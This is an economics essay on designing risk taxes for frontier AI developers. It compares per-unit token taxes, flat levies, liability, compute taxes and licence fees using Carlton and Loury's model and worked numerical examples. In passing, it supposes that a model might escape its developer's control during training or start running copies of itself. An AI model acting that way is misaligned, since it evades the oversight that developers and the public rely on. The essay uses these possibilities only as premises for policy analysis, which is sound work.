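In the five-developer market, if k developers pay a per-unit tax t, the price rises by k × t ÷ 6. The table gives the largest charges the taxed developers can pay without leaving the market, assuming all five sell the same product and have the same costs.

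| Developers that pay | Share of the tax added to the price | Largest tax per million tokens | Most the tax can raise | Most a flat levy can raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 31 cents | $1.46 billion | $500 million |
| 4 | 67% | 15 cents | $584 million | $400 million |
| 3 | 50% | 10 cents | $292 million | $300 million |
| 2 | 33% | 8 cents | $146 million | $200 million |
| 1 | 17% | 6 cents | $58 million | $100 million |

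With two untaxed rivals, the per-unit tax no longer has any advantage over the levy. The limit on the levy stays at $100 million per developer, because developers cannot pass the levy on with or without untaxed rivals.

A tax on the value of sales also cuts each taxed developer's profit more when fewer developers pay it. A 3% tax lowers that profit from $100 million to $60 million when all five developers pay, and to about $40 million when only three do. The rate that would drive a taxed developer out of the market falls from about 7.5% to about 5%.

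Which rivals escape the tax depends on where the government collects it. A tax on sales to customers in the country could cover a domestic cloud company that charges for access to an open-weight model, and a foreign developer if officials can make it pay. It would not cover a business that downloads the model and runs it on its own machines. Developers can win customers in other countries, as the Chinese company MiniMax did when it earned 61% of its first-half revenue outside China.

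The remaining question is whether customers see the untaxed models as good substitutes. Goldstein and Salib note that many of the followers' models are available for free. But Epoch AI doubts that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can fully match them. It considers three ways to catch up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' output. It finds training on the leaders' output the most promising, but guesses that this shrinks the gap several-fold without closing it.

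If Epoch AI is right, a developer with the best model can pass a tax on to customers for the hardest work, such as long software projects, because the free models can't do it as well. The developer can pass on much less for routine translation or customer service. Newcomers often start with routine work, so they would probably have the most trouble raising their prices. Price competition was already strong in late 2026, when OpenAI was making what The Straits Times calls "aggressive price cuts".

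### Which proposals are large enough

New York's assessment is too small to drive a developer out of the market under any plausible budget. A company with $501 million in revenue that owed $4 million would pay 0.8% of its revenue, and smaller companies are exempt. That company would not owe 10% of its revenue until the office's budget reached $250 million, split equally among five developers.

The starting rates in Casar's bill are also too low to drive out a developer with reasonable prospects, even one with two untaxed rivals, though they could push out one that was already close to leaving. But the rates rise with unemployment, and the tax on free use could deter a developer that planned to enter the market by giving away most of its tokens.

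A charge per token, like Cuban's, could do more damage to developers that sell cheaply. In the earlier example, a rate of 10 cents per million tokens was 20% of a cheap model's price. That is more than MiniMax's gross margin, so a company with similar costs would have to raise its prices, cut costs or stop selling that model. A rate of one cent would harm almost no developers.

Most developers would probably respond to a training-compute tax of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP by training less. The tax could still keep out a newcomer that was already planning the smallest run worth making. Tradable permits at the same price could also keep it out if only newcomers had to buy them.

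Sanders' equity levy could be large enough if it applied to future as well as existing companies and took more than 10%, the most the five-developer market could bear.

If Congress attached a licence or review fee of $1 million per model to a frontier-safety bill, the fee would be less than half a percent of the cost of a $225 million training run. OpenAI or Anthropic could still afford a fee of $50 million, but for the entrant, each model submitted would incur a fee equal to about 8% of its $600 million development outlay. A newcomer that needed three attempts to produce a good model would pay $150 million in fees.

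## Should a risk tax be fixed, per-unit or both?

The choice depends on whether the harm comes from how much developers sell or how many developers there are. Carlton and Loury worked out the right charges for a competitive industry of n identical firms that each produce q units. They write total harm as D(n, q), because the same total output can do different amounts of harm depending on how many firms produce it. In their example, a steel furnace pollutes when it starts up, regardless of how much steel it then makes, so ten small furnaces can pollute more than one large furnace that makes the same total amount of steel.

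A government that could run the whole industry would try to maximize

net benefit = value of nq units to buyers − n × C(q) − D(n, q)

where C(q) is one firm's cost of producing q units. It would have to choose both the output of each firm and the number of firms. Each firm should expand until the price, P, equals its marginal cost, C′(q), plus its share of the extra harm when every firm makes one more unit:

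P = C′(q) + (1 ÷ n) × ∂D/∂q

Another firm is worth having only if its sales cover both its own costs and the harm it adds, ∂D/∂n. At the best number of firms, the two sides are equal:

qP = C(q) + ∂D/∂n

Now suppose firms decide for themselves and pay a per-unit tax t and a fixed levy L. Each firm expands until P = C′(q) + t, and new firms enter until qP = C(q) + tq + L. These conditions match the government's if

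t = (1 ÷ n) × ∂D/∂q

L = ∂D/∂n − (q ÷ n) × ∂D/∂q

The levy is the harm that one more firm adds, minus the tax that it already pays on its sales.

A per-unit tax would be enough if the number of firms could not change. But when firms can enter and leave, the tax changes their number without changing their size, so in general it cannot correct both. The exception is harm that depends only on total output, for which the formula gives a fixed levy of zero.

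The earlier market with 30 small firms shows how much the second charge adds to net benefit. Suppose each firm causes harm of 44 by existing, plus 4 for each unit it sells. Free entry leaves the firms no profit, so net benefit is buyers' gains plus tax revenue minus harm.

| | No charge | Best tax alone (8.4) | Best levy alone (80) | Tax of 4 and levy of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 30 | 38.4 | 36.8 | 38 |
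| Sales per firm | 10 | 10 | 13.4 | 12 |
| Number of firms | 30 | 17.4 | 14.7 | 15 |
| Total harm | 2,520 | 1,462 | 1,438 | 1,380 |
| Net benefit | 480 | 1,009 | 1,040 | 1,080 |

Using both a fixed and a per-unit tax is best, but either one alone achieves most of the gain. A per-unit tax used alone has to be more than twice the harm from an extra unit, because it also has to cover the harm that firms do by existing. A government that could run only one of the two taxes well would lose fairly little here by dropping the other, provided it reset the rate of the one it kept.

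### Which AI risks call for a levy

Some AI risk resembles the furnace's start-up pollution. A model might escape its developer's control during training, or thieves might steal it before the developer sells any tokens. The table applies the two formulas to several kinds of harm. The letters r, s, ρ, A and v stand for amounts of money that a regulator would have to estimate.

| Source of harm | D(n, q) | Tax per unit | Levy per developer |
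|---|---|---|---|
| Use only | snq | s | 0 |
| Each developer, plus use | n(r + sq) | s | r |
| Rivalry, plus use | ρn² + snq | s | 2ρn |
| Too few developers, plus use | A ÷ n + snq | s | −A ÷ n² |
| Use, with more harm per unit from larger developers | vnq² | 2vq | −vq² |

If each developer has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, r is $100 million. A developer that expects to earn $60 million before paying a levy of that size will stay out. The levy is meant to keep it out, because it would add $60 million of value to the economy and $100 million of expected harm. This treats profit as the measure of what one more firm adds, as it is in Carlton and Loury's competitive market. But if the chance is one in 1,000, the right levy is $1 billion. Nobody can currently tell which of these probabilities is closer to the truth, so any estimate a regulator puts into the formula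 will be much less precise than the formula itself.

Rivalry may add risk because developers in a race skip tests. If ρ is $10 million, rivalry among five developers causes $250 million of harm, and among six it causes $360 million. The fifth developer added $90 million and a sixth would add $110 million, so the formula's levy of $100 million per developer falls between the two. Together the five levies raise $500 million, twice the harm from rivalry, because each developer also makes the race more dangerous for the others.

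A rivalry levy should rise with each developer that enters, reaching $120 million per developer when there are six. If New York splits its assessment equally, each new payer will instead reduce what the others owe.

Harm can also fall as developers enter, for example when it comes from the failure of a model that many customers depend on. If A is $1 billion, this harm is $200 million with five developers, and each would receive a subsidy of $40 million under the formula. Carlton and Loury suggest paying such a subsidy by exempting part of a firm's output from the tax, so that only firms that produce something can collect it. At a tax of 5 cents per million tokens, a $40 million subsidy would exempt 800 trillion tokens for each developer.

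With both kinds of harm, the levy is 2ρn − A ÷ n². On these figures, it is $60 million with five developers and about $18 million with four, but with three it becomes a subsidy of about $51 million. The same government could therefore have good reason to discourage a sixth developer from entering the market but subsidize the entry of a fourth.

### Taxing the harm itself

In 1986, Kohn replied that a corrective tax on emissions can produce the right number of firms without an additional levy. According to Wikipedia's *Pigovian tax*, Carlton and Loury answered that they had analyzed a tax on output, and that a single tax should fall on emissions in some cases and on output in others. Kohn accepted the distinction in another paper that year and corrected an earlier description of their tax as an emissions tax. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, describes their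 general result that a single tax fails when harm does not depend multiplicatively on whatever the government taxes.

Plott similarly argues in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes* that, except under restrictive conditions, it is a mistake to tax a factory's product when its smoke causes the harm. Spulber (1985), in *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, shows why taxing the smoke also leads to the right amount of entry. If n firms each emit e and the harm, D, depends only on total emissions, ne, one more firm adds D′(ne) × e of harm. A tax of D′(ne) per unit of emissions charges the firm exactly that amount.

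The earlier tax on each cyberattack cost a developer 44 for being in the market and 2.2 for each unit sold, so it already included a fixed levy. A government needs a separate fixed levy when it can count tokens but not attacks.

Spulber acknowledges that a tax on emissions may fail if harm depends separately on the number of firms, but dismisses this case as meaningless because only total emissions can do damage. That is reasonable for smoke but much less convincing for AI, where the number of rivals may itself affect how carefully each one tests its models. In that case, a regulator has no emission to tax, so Carlton and Loury's levy still has a role.

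A better reason to tax harm directly is that neither a token tax nor a levy rewards a developer for being careful. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion in damage, and $20 million of extra testing would halve that chance. The testing would prevent $25 million of expected harm, but the developer would owe the same token tax and levy with or without it. If the developer were liable for the damage, it would pay for the testing.

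Hamilton finds that full liability gives the right output, safety and number of firms in a competitive market, provided firms can pay for the damage they do. If the developer in the example has only $1 billion to lose, testing reduces its expected payments by only $5 million, so it will not spend $20 million on the testing. Hamilton reports that Ringleb and Wiggins found more small firms entering hazardous industries as liability grew. They attributed this partly to firms with too little money to pay claims and partly to firms that could close before claims arrived. A levy has an advantage here because the government collects it before anything goes wrong.

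However, liability can increase entry even when no firms are insolvent. In Hamilton's model, liability can make firms smaller if it mostly raises the cost of harm that grows quickly with output, and the market may then have room for more firms. More entry after a change in liability law therefore does not by itself show that firms are avoiding liability.

### Large developers and market power

The firms in Carlton and Loury's model are too small to affect the price, which describes frontier AI poorly. When sellers already produce too little, a tax that covers all the harm can make matters worse, as in the cement simulation. James Buchanan made this argument about monopolists in 1969, and A. H. Barnett turned it into a formula in 1980. In Barnett's formula, the best tax falls further below the harm as the gap between price and marginal cost grows. *Effluent taxation in monopoly markets* credits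 Asch and Seneca with a similar point, that whether charging a monopolist for all its harm helps depends on how large the harm is relative to that gap.

The argument also applies when there are a few sellers. In the five-developer market, if the harm is s dollars per million tokens and the number of developers stays at n, the best tax in the same units is

t = s − (6 − s) ÷ n

In the formula, 6 is the gap in dollars between running costs and the most any buyer would pay. With five developers and harm of $1 per million tokens, the best tax is zero, because the developers' market power already raises the price by $1. If the harm is $1.20, the best tax is 24 cents. If the harm is below $1, the formula gives a subsidy.

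Entry complicates this. N. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed in 1986 that free entry tends to bring in too many firms when they sell the same product and each newcomer takes customers from the others. This happens in the five-developer market. When products differ, free entry can instead bring in too few firms, because newcomers do not collect the full value of the variety they add.

In *Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure*, Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas (1994) model polluting firms in a market with free entry. They find that the best pollution tax, used alone, can exceed the harm from each unit of pollution. In that case, a licence fee combined with a tax below that harm can do better.

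The five-developer market shows how this can happen. Suppose each million tokens used does 20 cents of harm and the government pays no subsidies. Without a licence fee, the best per-unit tax is just over 31 cents per million tokens. This is more than the harm because it is the lowest rate that makes the fifth developer leave. A licence fee can keep developers out without taxing each sale.

| | No charge | Tax of just over 31 cents | Licence fee of $1.4 billion, no tax |
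|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Tokens sold | 5 quadrillion | 4.6 quadrillion | 4 quadrillion |
| Harm | $1.0 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Net benefit | $12.0 billion | $12.4 billion | $13.4 billion |

Almost all of the improvement comes from lower total spending on development, and very little from less harm. Buyers pay $3 per million tokens under the licence fee instead of $2. The case for the fee is therefore a case for a more concentrated market, and it is much weaker if developers' models differ.

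A per-unit tax can also drive out a large firm whose benefits exceed its harm. Collinge and Oates (1982), in *Efficiency in Pollution Control in the Short and Long Runs*, consider a polluter big enough that its own emissions raise the harm from each further unit. Suppose the marginal harm from an AI developer rises steadily from zero to 20 over ten units. A tax of 20 on every unit, equal to the harm from the last one, collects 200, although the total harm is only 100. If the developer is worth 150 to the economy before counting harm, it leaves because the tax exceeds that value, and the economy loses a net benefit of 50.

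A fixed subsidy of 100 would solve this, as would a tax rate that rises with each unit. If marginal harm fell with output, the developer would instead need to pay a fixed levy on top of the per-unit tax. Collinge and Oates doubt that such fixed payments would appeal to governments, and propose permits with different rents so that a polluter's total bill matches the actual damage.

### Training, use or computing

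Mowshowitz thinks the greatest danger lies in training, so he would tax training runs instead of use, ideally at a rate that rises with their size. Large training runs are also easier to find than every computer that runs a model. And if a dangerous system started running copies of itself, a tax on use would come far too late to stop it.

In the formulas, this claim means that r is large and s is small. A rising rate would also burden followers less than a flat levy. If the tax grew with the square of a run's computing, a run ten times as large would be taxed a hundred times as much. Developers would then have a reason to split up their runs, so the regulator would have to add together all the training behind a model.

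The best reply is that a tax on use also affects training, because it makes a successful model less profitable. In the earlier quality model, a 20% sales tax reduced training as much as a 25% training tax did. A training tax also does nothing about criminals using a model that already exists. But Mowshowitz is right that a charge per call could encourage bigger models. Spulber attributes to Plott a similar warning that a tax on output can increase emissions.

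*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* opposes any tax on computing because other businesses use it to make things. The post relies on a result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that governments should leave inputs to production untaxed and redistribute from the output. A tax on computing raises costs for all its users, including drug companies and weather services. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* adds that higher costs would discourage smaller firms most and push investment abroad.

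Diamond and Mirrlees's result is about raising money, though, and does not cover inputs that harm outsiders. Spulber finds that the price of such an input should include the harm it does, so that firms use less of it. This supports a charge on frontier training, if that is what creates the danger, but not on the computing behind a weather forecast. The objection is therefore strong only against a broad tax. The post's other complaint, that companies would relabel their computing to escape a narrow definition, is harder to answer.

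ITIF's point about investment abroad also matters for a risk tax, though ITIF does not discuss external harm. If half the developers that a levy keeps out start up in another country and are just as dangerous there, the levy removes only half of the risk from those developers, so it should be about half of r. If they all moved, a levy in one country would reduce competition at home without reducing risk.

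Instead of taxing risk, a government could limit how much computing each developer may use. In Spulber's analysis of pollution limits, letting every firm pollute up to a limit for free attracts new firms, so total pollution ends up too high even though each firm obeys the rule. A computing limit that was right for five developers could likewise allow too much risk if entry raised the number to ten. Tradable permits with a fixed total avoid this problem.

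### When developers and regulators disagree about risk

Even a tax on the right activity can fail if developers do not believe in the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that is more optimistic than the public about a new AI system. The developer can first release the system to a limited number of users, learn something about its effects, and then decide whether to sell it to everyone.

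Suppose a release would earn $50 million and might do $1 billion of damage to other people. The regulator puts the chance of that damage at 10%, and the developer puts it at 1%. If the developer has to pay for any damage after it occurs, it expects to pay $10 million and goes ahead, although the regulator expects $100 million of harm. Charging the developer $100 million beforehand would stop the release.

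An advance charge is harder to set correctly for the trial. An optimistic developer expects good results and a profitable release, so it runs too large a trial. The regulator could correct for this if it knew what the developer believed, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator set the size of the trial and then approve or withdraw the system according to the results. In their model, this achieves the best possible outcome, which even the best ordinary tax generally does not.

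Their model has only one developer, so they do not consider entry. But their argument suggests that liability could favour the wrong entrants, because the developers that most underestimate the danger also expect to pay the least. A levy based on the regulator's estimate of the danger would charge developers the same regardless of their own estimates.

Approval has weaknesses too. It comes too late to prevent harm during training, and a small trial may reveal nothing about rare or slow effects. In the model, a smaller trial is less likely to produce useful information, and in an extreme case only a release to the whole population is sure to produce it. The model also uses the public's beliefs to evaluate outcomes, so if the developer rather than the public is right about the risk, a cautious regulator will withdraw something useful.

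*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how the price of computing affects safety in a race between AI developers. Developers divide their spending between performance, which helps them beat their rivals, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. When the developers are alike, more expensive computing makes them safer only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. Otherwise, a tax on computing could increase the danger. The paper also finds that subsidizing a developer much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually helps, but subsidizing one only somewhat more concerned often makes things worse. Exempting "responsible" developers from a levy could therefore do harm if they are only somewhat more concerned about safety.

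These results come from numerical solutions for chosen parameters, so they are better evidence that these problems could occur than that they would. Regulators could also exempt computing used for safety tests from a tax on computing, if they could identify it, but developers would then have a reason to label more of their work as safety testing.

### Are fewer developers safer?

To apply Carlton and Loury's theorem, a regulator must already know how the number of developers affects harm, because the theorem takes the damage function D(n, q) as given. A regulator who thinks each new developer adds danger will get a levy from the formula, and one who thinks each new developer reduces it may get a subsidy.

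The simplest argument for having fewer developers is that each one adds another chance of a catastrophe. If each has an independent 2% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6% with five developers and 7.8% with four. But if the fifth developer's departure raises each remaining developer's chance to 2.5%, the total is again about 9.6%.

Such a rise is possible because the survivors may train larger models. In the quality model, after a levy drove out the fifth developer, each of the remaining four spent about 10% more on training. If risk grew with roughly the 2.4th power of training spending, the risk from each would rise by a quarter, which would cancel the benefit of having one fewer developer. The levy would still make people safer if risk grew more slowly than that, but would do harm if it grew faster. A training tax has an advantage here because, in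 the same model, it makes every developer train less without driving any out.

A developer's exit might also give the survivors more time for testing, which would strengthen the case for the levy, but this would depend on which developer left. A flat levy is most likely to remove a struggling follower, and one that is six months behind may put very little pressure on the leaders.
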